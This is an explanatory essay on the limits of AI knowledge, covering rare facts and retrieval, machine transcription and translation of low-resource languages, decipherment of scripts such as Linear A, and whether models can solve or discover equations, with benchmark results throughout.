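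The researchers started from web pages that developers' quality filters would normally remove from training text, because these pages contain many rarely mentioned facts. A language model compared related pages and picked out pairs that contradicted each other. For example, one page says that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and another says 27 August. The researchers turned about 4,100 contradictions into 8,254 questions. They kept 1,094 after checking that independent sources supported both answers, and human reviewers examined the results.

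Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best of the 32 models. From memory, it gave both accounts for 52.4 per cent of the questions and only one for 45.3 per cent. For 2.4 per cent, it gave no correct account or added a false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gave both accounts about half the time. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave both for only 5.5 per cent on average.

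The researchers counted how many pages in their collection supported each account. Models were more likely to give both accounts when the less common one appeared on more pages. More pages for the common account mainly helped them give that one. The collection is only a stand-in for the models' actual training text, so these are correlations.

A model that gives only one account hasn't necessarily forgotten the other. Mother Teresa was baptised on 27 August, and a model that gives her birthday as 26 August may have rejected the later date as a confusion with her baptism. Pan and colleagues give examples in which reasoning led a model to treat one account as the consensus and leave out the other. Reasoning helped most large models, however, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points.

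Different models also missed different accounts. Choosing the best of the 32 models' answers to each question would give both accounts for 81.2 per cent of the questions and at least one for every question. For the other 206 questions, no model gave both. Some of the missing knowledge is therefore specific to one developer's training, but some is missing from all the models.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

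A quiz tests only the facts its designers thought to ask about. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, instead had models write encyclopedias from memory, without access to any documents. In the general version, a model writes an article, then writes articles on the subjects mentioned in the first, and repeats the process with each new article. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and two models with downloadable parameters, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, wrote about 120,000 each.

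A million articles is about a seventh of the number in English Wikipedia. That comparison doesn't measure how much the model knows, because the researchers could have stopped before the model ran out of subjects, and an article can contain little information or be wrong.

A follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), describes a collection of about 1.3 million articles and checks individual claims in a sample of them. It reports that the models failed more often by leaving information out than by stating something false. The high hallucination rates in AA-Omniscience come from a different task. A model writing its own article can keep to what it knows, whereas a question about coal coke forces it to answer on that exact point or abstain.

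Gaps of this kind are hard for readers to notice. A false date may look suspicious, but nothing in an article shows that it has left out a village's founding year.

### What retrieval changes

Most people who use a chatbot don't need it to answer from memory, because it can search the web. Searching makes it much more accurate on single, well-documented facts. On SimpleQA, the test that Lin and colleagues used, GPT-4o answered 38 per cent of the questions correctly from memory. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90 per cent correctly.

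Search also overcomes the training cutoff and the need for hundreds of exposures, but searching well still depends on what the model has learned. Jackson and colleagues note that it may need to understand a question's context or recognise an acronym before it can search efficiently. It also has to detect when it needs to search. A model that is confident of a wrong founding year may not look it up, so a high hallucination rate can be a problem even when the model can search the web.

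Retrieval helps less with longer, more specialised answers. In February 2026 Dongyang Fan and colleagues published HalluHard, a set of 950 conversations about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Models had to cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge checked the claims against those sources. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but about 30 per cent of its claims still failed, roughly half the rate without search. Models often cited real documents that did not support their claims. Stronger models have come out since, so the 30 per cent figure may be out of date.

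This kind of error is closer to careless reading than to forgetting. A model can find the right court judgment and still attribute to it a rule that the judge never stated. Having the text makes a correct answer possible, but the model still has to work out what the text says and keep to it.

The source may also be wrong, so a model that looks up an entry and copies it perfectly can still give a wrong answer. When Li checked obscure Wikidata entries against the web, about 95 per cent of founding years were correct, but only 25 per cent of company headquarters were. His samples were small, with about 120 checks in all. Some entries were out of date. Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, California, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. Other entries credited sculptures to the foundry that cast them instead of the artist.

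## Languages: how many a machine has learned and how many it could

A chatbot can search for a fact it has forgotten, but it can't use the page it finds unless it can read the language. Most of the world's languages have no Wikipedia edition.

### How many languages there are

Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages, lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. Its *Welcome to the 26th edition*, from 2023, explains that nobody can know the total precisely, because it changes as people learn more about little-known languages.

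The total also depends on where a dialect becomes a language, and no scientific rule settles that. Danes and Norwegians can mostly understand each other, yet their languages count as two. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech system from Meta and counts anything that has its own code in an international standard, ISO 639-3. Even in that standard, a single code for Malay covers 36 others, including Indonesian. For finer distinctions, the paper uses Glottolog, another catalogue, which lists varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, separately. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, counts Mandarin twice because people write it in both traditional and simplified characters. Claims about how many languages a machine knows can therefore differ just because the counting methods do.

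It is also unclear how many languages have a written form. Keren's team cites a database that lacks enough information about the scripts of 2,586 languages. Some of these may well have a script, but at most about 4,600 languages are known to have one. The two Meta papers indicate how much material exists for a machine to learn from.

| Material | Languages |
|---|---|
| At least one entry in PanLex, a collection of dictionaries | over 6,000 |
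| Recorded speech in the largest collection, mostly religious | over 4,000 |
| Text on the web in a language that software can identify | over 2,000 |
| Bible translations | over 2,000 |
| At least 1,000 entries in PanLex | 1,012 |

A machine can reach most people much more easily than it can learn most languages. Nearly half the world's population speaks one of 20 languages as a mother tongue, and 88 per cent speaks one of the top 200 as a first or second language.

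### Writing down speech

Meta's speech recognition system turns speech into text in more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system had covered. Keren and colleagues tested it on 1,570 languages, and in 78 per cent of them it made at most one error per ten characters.

That is a lenient standard. An English word averages about six characters, including the space after it, so one error in ten characters would mean about three errors in every five words. Most of the languages had lower error rates, and the average was 7 errors per 100 characters.

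The system met the standard in 95 per cent of languages with at least 10 hours of transcribed speech for training, but in only 36 per cent of those with less.

Keren's team also built a version that can transcribe a language it wasn't trained on if a speaker supplies a few transcribed recordings. Given ten examples, it made 14 errors per 100 characters across 32 such languages, compared with 26 for the best system that had no examples. In one test, the researchers left German out of the training. A system without examples transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes". The version with examples transcribed it as "was komt als nächstes", missing one letter.

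The system can do all of this without knowing what the words mean. Similarly, a typist who knows how to spell a language's sounds can take dictation in it without understanding it.

### Translation

Google Translate supports about 250 languages (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). Alastruey and colleagues report that Meta's translation system can translate from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with better than near-random results.

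Translations that are better than near-random can still be poor. The researchers estimated how human judges would rate translations into English from 1,560 languages, on a scale where 5 is perfect. A score of 2.5 means roughly that the translation conveys a sentence's core meaning most of the time. The new system reached 2.5 in 440 languages, about twice as many as NLLB-200, Meta's system from four years earlier. But both systems reached 3.5, which the team calls good, in only about 130 languages.

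Even these figures may overstate how well the system translates, because the test text was the Gospel of John and the system had trained on other parts of the Bible. It may do much worse with other kinds of writing, such as text messages.

Translation quality also depends on the amount of data. The table gives scores for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model on a separate test of 275 languages that doesn't use the Bible. The score, chrF++, ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a human translation.

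| Translated sentence pairs available | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| Under 1,000 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

A Bible translation plus one other source provides about 40,000 sentence pairs. Machines can translate some languages well with far fewer, and Alastruey's team thinks this is because those languages closely resemble one with plenty of text.

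The same resemblance helps explain why machines read rare languages better than they write them. Someone who knows Spanish can make out much of a Portuguese newspaper but can't write an article for it. When translating from English, other models produced near-random output in all but 300 to 400 of the 1,560 languages, and they often wrote in the wrong language.

People also rated Meta's translations directly for 57 language pairs. The average was 3.4, compared with 2.7 for the strongest rival. Both systems mostly failed on three of the pairs, including Spanish to Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

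### Leading models and conversation

The most capable chatbots depend on data in the same way. *M-GATE* (2026) had them translate texts into another language and back, and compared the results with each language's share of web text. Letting the models reason first improved their translations in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test can miss mistakes, because if a model uses the wrong word on the way out and reads it in the same wrong sense on the way back, the final text matches the original.

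M-GATE also tests whether models can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Without thinking, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than chance. Thinking helped it and most other models, but some models became worse at judging grammar even as their translations improved. Conveying meaning is therefore a partly separate skill from knowing what a native speaker would accept.

Conversation requires both, and a machine must also follow slang, unfinished sentences and changes of subject. The number of languages a machine can transcribe or translate therefore doesn't show how many it can converse in. Alastruey and colleagues say that none of their automatic measures can show whether text in a rare language is grammatical or natural. Counting the languages in which a chatbot can converse would require fluent speakers of each one to judge it, and such speakers are hard to find for many small languages.

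### Learning Kalamang from a book

Even Meta's systems leave out more than 5,000 living languages, most of which will never have a million translated sentences. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested a way around this shortage with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that barely appears on the web. They gave a model a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 translated sentences, all in its prompt, and then asked it to translate new sentences.

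The models of the time produced recognisable translations but did worse than a person who had no prior knowledge of the language and studied the same materials. The experiment became well known as a sign that a machine could learn a language from one book.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) examines which part of the book had helped. The researchers separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its grammar explanations, then gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each part in turn. The scores are again chrF++.

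| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's example sentences, a separate word list and 400 more sentences | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, the same word list and the same 400 sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of the improvement. The model translated into English no better with the whole book than with the examples alone. The explanations seem to help a little with translation into Kalamang, but Aycock's team found that the scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared anywhere in the prompt. The explanations contain some extra Kalamang words, enough to account for the gain. The team found the same pattern with Nepali and Guarani.

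Grammatical information can help a model with some tasks. Adding a long list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English to the examples helped Gemini tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. But for translation, the model learned mainly from the book's translated example sentences.

For *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages defined completely by formal rules, including their vocabulary. They gave models the rules without any example translations. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest sets of rules and the shortest sentences, so a model can translate from a grammar alone. Its accuracy fell sharply as the number of rules approached the several thousand that a human language needs. Models often picked the wrong word, invented one or left the original untranslated.

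The two results are compatible because GPT-5 is a stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a formal rule is easier to apply than a linguist's prose. Petty and colleagues also found that overlap scores such as chrF++ made translations look considerably more accurate than they were, which is a reason to treat all the Kalamang scores with caution.

Later work suggests that using a grammar book is a skill models can learn. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for 11 languages or varieties, and rewarded it for translations close to the correct ones. The model's score for translating into Kalamang, which was not among the 11, rose from 26 to 35 on a related measure. Ordinary training on correct translations of the same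 sentences raised the score only to 29, and made the model worse at four other languages it hadn't seen.

These translations are still rough. But Aycock and colleagues note that more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar. A machine that used these books as well as a good linguist does could begin to learn thousands of languages.

A machine could also learn a living language from its speakers, not just from the book. Linguists learn undescribed languages by asking speakers questions, and children learn without any book. No known principle would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same for all 7,170 living languages, though it would need the speakers' time and consent. Keren and colleagues warn that outsiders who build such systems without involving the speakers risk taking their language data and giving little of value back.

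### Facts that stay in one language

Language models often can't answer a question in Japanese about something they learned in German, though a person fluent in both languages normally can. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts such as the name of the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Of the 12 languages in the test, only German had a Wikipedia article about the actor, Tobias Meister.

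The researchers wrote 384 questions from articles of this kind and translated each into the other 11 languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the eight models overall, answered correctly in both the original language and a second one about 42 per cent of the time. When it answered correctly in the original language, it also did so in the second language 65 per cent of the time.

Whether a fact carried over from one language to another depended more on a shared script than on whether the languages were related. Every fact that Gemini knew in German carried over to Indonesian, which is unrelated but also uses the Latin alphabet. Only 23.5 per cent of its Portuguese facts carried over to Japanese. Each pair of languages had a few dozen questions at most, so the exact figures are uncertain. One plausible reason is that names look the same in languages with the same script, so a name in the question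 can lead the model to the fact.

Hints helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model, carry more facts from one language to another. The share rose from 62 per cent without help to 70 per cent when the prompt named the original language, 76 per cent when it gave the article's title, and 96 per cent when it included the article's first ten sentences in the original language. The model could therefore read one language and answer in the other, and its main difficulty was recall. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family had learned more facts, but the share that carried over rose only slowly above 14 billion parameters.

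All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones that write out reasoning before answering may do better. The test also assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia was rare in the model's training text in that language, which is only approximately true. The test still shows that adding a language to a model doesn't automatically make everything the model has learned available in that language.

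### How much text a decipherment needs

Some languages have no living speakers, and the surviving text may be too short for anyone to decipher. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to estimate the amount of text a codebreaker needs, which he called the unicity distance.

Suppose a cipher replaces each letter of an English message with another letter, always the same one.

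1. The 26 letters can be rearranged in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways. Finding the right arrangement, or key, takes log₂(4 × 10²⁶), or about 88 bits.
2. If every string of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is redundancy.
3. A wrong key normally produces gibberish. The chance that it turns *n* letters into sensible English is about 2^(−3.2*n*).
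4. The number of wrong keys that produce sensible English is therefore about 2^(88 − 3.2*n*), which falls to one when *n* is 88/3.2, or about 28 letters.

If a coded message has 20 letters, around 17 million wrong keys still give sensible English, although many of them differ only in letters that the message doesn't use. A 40-letter message almost certainly has only one sensible reading, which a more intelligent codebreaker can find faster. But if the message is very short, several readings fit equally well, and even a more intelligent codebreaker can't tell which is right without some other clue.

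An unknown language in an unknown script is far harder to decipher than the cipher in this example, where the codebreaker already knows English. A decipherer has to work out the sound of each sign, the meaning of each word and the rules of grammar from the same text. As a rough comparison, matching 2,000 words to 2,000 meanings takes about 19,000 bits, more than 200 times as many as the cipher's key. The decipherer also doesn't know what a sensible sentence looks like in that language, and so has no obvious way to reject a wrong reading.

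### Linear A

Linear A, the script of the Minoan civilisation in Bronze Age Crete, is the best-known case. It appears on about 1,400 inscriptions, mostly clay tablets, according to Proto Thema's *“Rosetta Stone” of the internet could help researchers finally solve puzzle*. The South African technology magazine Stuff puts the whole surviving text at about 7,500 characters, which averages only five or six per inscription.

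Adkins (2026), in *Cracking the code*, points out that every successful decipherment of an ancient language has had an anchor, usually a text in two languages, like the Rosetta Stone, or a known related language. Linear A has neither. But many of its signs resemble those of Linear B, a later script from Crete and mainland Greece that was used to write Greek, so scholars can roughly pronounce much of Linear A without understanding it.

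In 1974, the archaeologist Elizabeth Barber calculated how much text it takes to decipher different kinds of script. She concluded that there is barely enough Linear A text to prove a decipherment if the language is related to one we know, and not enough if it is unrelated. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), she says that too little has turned up since then to change this conclusion. She adds that when there is too little text to prove a decipherment, nobody can disprove one either, which is why mistaken ones are so hard to get rid of.

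AI tools have made it easier to produce new claims of decipherment. In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught engineer, announced that he had deciphered Linear A with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to *Self-Taught Engineer Claims Linear A Decipherment Using AI Tools* (2026), he proposes sounds for 40 signs and meanings for 408 terms, and identifies the language as an extinct relative of Hebrew and Arabic. PulseAugur's *AI Engineer Claims Decipherment of Ancient Linear A Script* reports that linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge are reviewing the work, but this does not mean they accept it.

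Barber's argument counts especially against this claim. Semitic languages such as Hebrew put a word's basic meaning in its consonants and much of its grammar in its vowels, while each Linear A sign stands for a consonant and a vowel together. She therefore groups Semitic with unrelated languages, for which the surviving text is too short for proof. Di Mino could still be right, but a long list of matching words would not establish it, because with so little text and so many possible Semitic roots, a determined search will find matches by chance.

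Woods and Jemelka, who are also using AI tools on Linear A, make a more modest claim. They accept that the grammar, vocabulary and language family are unresolved, and concentrate on the tablets that record accounts, where the numbers can help check what a word means. If the same word keeps appearing beside a figure that equals the sum of the entries above it, the word very probably means "total", whatever language it belongs to.

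A script is easier to decipher when scholars already know something of its language. A France 24 report quoted in Language Log's *Archive for Decipherment* describes the archaeologist François Desset's work on Linear Elamite, a 4,000-year-old script from Iran. Scholars already knew some Elamite from texts in cuneiform, which they can read. The Long Now Foundation's *The Codes AI Can't Crack* notes that other scripts, such as Rongorongo from Easter Island, survive in only thousands or even hundreds of inscriptions, mostly in unknown languages.

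A superintelligence would probably do better than people at comparing Linear A with every known language, and might decipher it if one of them is a close relative. If none is, the superintelligence would need more inscriptions. A single long text in both Linear A and Egyptian could help more than any amount of computing, but nobody knows whether one survives.

### Languages that left no record

Many living languages could disappear before anyone records them properly. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) reports that Ethnologue classes 3,193 languages, or 44 per cent, as endangered because their speakers are starting to pass on a more dominant language to their children. What a future machine can learn about these languages depends partly on the recordings people make now. Keren's team paid speakers of more than 300 languages to talk about whatever interested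 them, and recorded an average of 10 hours in each. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing in detail how the local birds nest.

Ethnologue also lists 454 extinct languages, but it can list only those that somebody recorded. Writing is little more than 5,000 years old, while people have been talking for at least tens of thousands of years. If the world had 5,000 languages at any one time and each lasted 1,000 years before it died out or changed into another, people have spoken 250,000 languages in the past 50,000 years. The true number could be several times larger or smaller, partly because nobody can say exactly when one language, such as Latin, became another, such as Italian.

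Linguists can recover parts of some lost languages from their descendants. English "father", Latin *pater* and Sanskrit *pitar* resemble each other systematically, as do thousands of other words, so their common ancestor must have had a similar word, although nobody wrote it down. A superintelligence could probably take this method further. But the evidence gets weaker with time, as words drop out of use and sounds change, and most specialists doubt that the method works beyond about 10,000 years.

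A language that died out without leaving descendants or written records may survive only in a few place names or borrowed words. The rest can't be worked out, because the link between a word's sound and its meaning is mostly arbitrary. Nothing about a dog determines whether people call it *dog*, *perro* or *inu*. A machine could invent a plausible language for the people who painted the caves at Lascaux 17,000 years or more ago, with a full grammar and dictionary, but it couldn't check whether any of the words were right.

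## Equations: knowing them, solving them and finding new ones

Unlike an invented word for "dog" in a lost language, an invented law of falling bodies can be checked by dropping a stone. So in physics, a machine could find equations that people don't have and show that they work. "Knowing" an equation could mean being able to write it down, tell when it applies, solve it for a particular case, or discover it.

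### One line of fluid dynamics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For a fluid that barely compresses, such as water, they fit on one line:

ρ(∂**u**/∂*t* + **u**·∇**u**) = −∇*p* + μ∇²**u**,  with ∇·**u** = 0

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, ρ is its density and μ is its viscosity, or resistance to flow. The main equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is mass times acceleration, and the right side is the force from the surrounding pressure plus the drag of the neighbouring fluid. The last equation means that as much fluid enters any region as leaves it.

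**Reciting** this line is easy for a language model because it appears in many textbooks and web pages. Even if physicists had published ten million different equations of 1,000 bits each, a model with 5 billion parameters could store them all at 2 bits per parameter. The obscure ones would still be harder to learn, like any rare fact, because they would appear less often in the training data.

Applying the equation correctly also requires knowing its assumptions, which the equation itself doesn't state. It assumes that the fluid barely compresses, which is false for air moving near the speed of sound. It assumes a constant viscosity, but ketchup gets runnier when shaken. It also treats the fluid as continuous, but at the height of the International Space Station, air molecules travel for kilometres between collisions, so the equation gives the wrong drag on the station.

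**Solving** it can be much harder. A student can work out on paper how water flows smoothly through a straight pipe, but fast flows are turbulent, with large whirls that break up into smaller ones. By a standard rule of thumb, a simulation that captures every whirl needs about Re^(9/4) grid points. Re is the Reynolds number, which measures how far the fluid's momentum outweighs its viscosity.

For an airliner's wing, Re is around 50 million, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ points. Storing the velocity and pressure at each one would take about 7 billion gigabytes, hundreds of times the memory of the largest supercomputers. Engineers therefore approximate the small whirls and test designs in wind tunnels. A superintelligence might find better approximations, but chaos would still limit how long a detailed prediction stayed accurate.

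### CritPt

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) introduced CritPt, a test of applying and solving equations, in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. More than 50 physicists wrote problems based on their own research. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the original version has 71 challenges, divided into about 190 smaller steps. The problems are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Each answer is a number, a formula or a short program that a computer can mark.

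The Decoder reports that in an early independent evaluation, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, solving 9.1 per cent of the problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came second with 4.9 per cent. By late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the original problems, 35.7 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*.

Zhu's team has since released CritPt v2, a revised set of 70 problems on which models can also run code. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because both the problems and the tools have changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, seven leading models solved 30 of the problems in all five attempts when version 2 came out. That means each of those models scored at least 43 per cent on the full set. Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40 problems in its main index, because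 the easy ones no longer separate the best models.

These are impressive results on problems that take expertise, but the physicists had already chosen a question with a definite answer and described the system, as a supervisor does for a new student. A researcher also has to decide which question is worth asking and whether the known equations apply.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

Mathematicians have asked whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, or whether the equations can break down, for instance because the speed at some point grows without limit. No simulation can settle this question. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had found the answer.

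Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". Human mathematicians were close to a solution, so the result doesn't show that the problem was beyond people. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes the model's effort as a large swarm of agents that reportedly used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

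A correct proof answers a question about what solutions to the equations can do, but it doesn't calculate the flow over a wing, which is what an engineer would mean by solving them. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could eventually improve models of turbulence and lift. Someone would first have to extract that understanding from the proof.

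### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released many more results on 6 October 2026. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results, or roughly one family for every 11 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI presents these as new proofs, unlike GPT-5's "solutions" to Erdős problems a year earlier, which had come from existing papers.

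International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the best-known claims. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Another is an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. A third concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. A claimed proof by OpenAI's model would show that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

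Many, but not all, of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI plans to add more. Anyone relying on a particular result has to check the repository for a Lean version. The company accepts that proofs without a formal check may contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to verify that the statement the computer checked matches the problem mathematicians had in mind.

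Press reports differ on how thoroughly the results were independently checked before release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's new mathematical advisory group confirmed the results, while International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because the group's job was to advise on how to publish the results.

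Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones. If each was in a different manuscript, about 2 per cent of the manuscripts had a known fault within days. The true share is probably higher, since experts can take months or years to review a major proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, raised a different doubt. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, which doesn't affect whether they are correct. But without the prompts, nobody can tell how much help the model had.

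If most of the results survive scrutiny, they will be strong evidence that a machine can find mathematics that nobody knew. But discovering a law of physics requires data, because no proof can establish which of many consistent laws the universe follows.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted their positions very well without explaining them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity,

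*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law also covers tides, comets and falling apples.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step from Kepler to Newton. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones, using about 20 billion tokens of coordinates and no other data.

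The network predicted planets' positions very accurately, even in solar systems it had not been trained on. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet. A network that had already worked out masses, distances and their role in gravity should need only a few examples, since the force is a simple combination of them. But its forces were poor, even for our own solar system. To find out what rule it seemed to follow, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula matching a set of numbers. Here are three of the five formulas it found, each from a different sample of solar systems:

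| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

These formulas have no physical meaning, and a network that had learned one law would have given the same formula each time. The researchers concluded that the network relied on a collection of rules of thumb. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had kept only the information they needed to predict the next move.

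### How fair was the orbit test?

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, just as a heavy stone and a light one fall together, so the network couldn't work out the force on a planet from its path alone. In the search for formulas, Vafa's team therefore gave the network two true forces from each test system, which was enough to fix the unknown masses if the network had learned how force varies with distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The formula from that network was also wrong.

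Other problems with the test are harder to dismiss. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, so Kepler's ellipses predicted the data perfectly and learning about forces would not have improved the network's predictions. The strange formulas may also make the network look worse than it is, because a program that searches for the best short formula will return one even when the numbers are too messy for any to fit. The comparison model that did recover Newton's law received the true masses, distances and velocities, while the network had to infer them.

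*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the network failed and finds that a few changes to its design make a large difference. The most important was to limit how many past positions the network could use. A network given a long series of them can predict the next position by continuing the ellipse. If it has only the last two, it must calculate how much the planet's velocity is changing, which depends on the force. Networks restricted in this way developed an internal representation of the force.

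The researchers knew in advance which restriction would help, because in Newton's physics the future depends only on the present state. Someone studying unknown physics would have to guess. The result still counts against any claim that transformers can't learn physical laws, though an accurate forecast isn't enough evidence that a transformer has learned one.

Vafa's team also tested the language models OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can all reproduce Newton's law. The team gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and asked for the other outcomes. Most of the predictions were poor, so the models apparently did not identify the law as relevant. This was a small trial with models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

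### Three frames of a falling apple

The orbit network failed to learn the law from billions of numbers, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, has argued that a superintelligence would need almost no data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker in patterns that turn out to be pictures from another universe. The people in the story, who are much cleverer than we are, work out much of that universe's physics from a few frames. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

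He argues by counting bits. One high-definition frame contains about 50 million bits before compression. Each bit of evidence can at best halve the number of theories that remain, so 10,000 bits that each do this could pick out a law that takes 10,000 bits to write down. By this measure, human scientists waste nearly all the evidence they see.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal replied in 2023, in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?*, that far too many laws fit so little data. We can't tell from the number of bits in a video how many of them bear on gravity. At 30 frames a second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple dropped from rest falls about 2 cm. Under Newton's law, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the ground. Over 2 cm, this changes the apple's position by about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is less than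 the width of an atom and far less than the millimetre that a pixel might cover.

Constant gravity, Newton's law and a law in which gravity falls with the cube of distance therefore fit the frames equally well. The predictions of general relativity differ from Newton's by even less here. Because the camera didn't record these differences, even a more intelligent learner couldn't tell from the frames which law is correct.

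Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that he wrote only that the machine would consider the theory. But that is a weak claim, because Solomonoff's ideal learner has every computable theory on its list before it sees a single frame, without knowing which are true. His defenders can also point to other clues in the picture, such as a bent blade of grass, which shows how weight balances stiffness, and colours and shadows, which contain clues about light. These would rule out many theories, but they also bring in new unknowns, such as what grass is made of.

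Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible if the learner already knows a good deal. An astronomer who assumes that the Sun's pull weakens as some power of distance, 1/*rⁿ*, can find *n* from just two planets. For circular orbits, this assumption makes the square of a planet's year proportional to *r*^(*n*+1). Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its year is 11.86 times as long. Since 11.86² and 5.20³ are both about 141, *n* + 1 must be 3, so *n* is 2, which gives the inverse-square law.

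The astronomer's result depended mostly on the assumption. If the astronomer had also allowed laws with a second term that matters only very close to the Sun, data from two planets could not have ruled them out. Einstein needed few new measurements to reach general relativity in 1915, but he started from two centuries of physics based on a huge number of old ones. A real superintelligence would also start from that physics, since it could read the textbooks, so the three-frame case is little guide to how fast it would make new discoveries.

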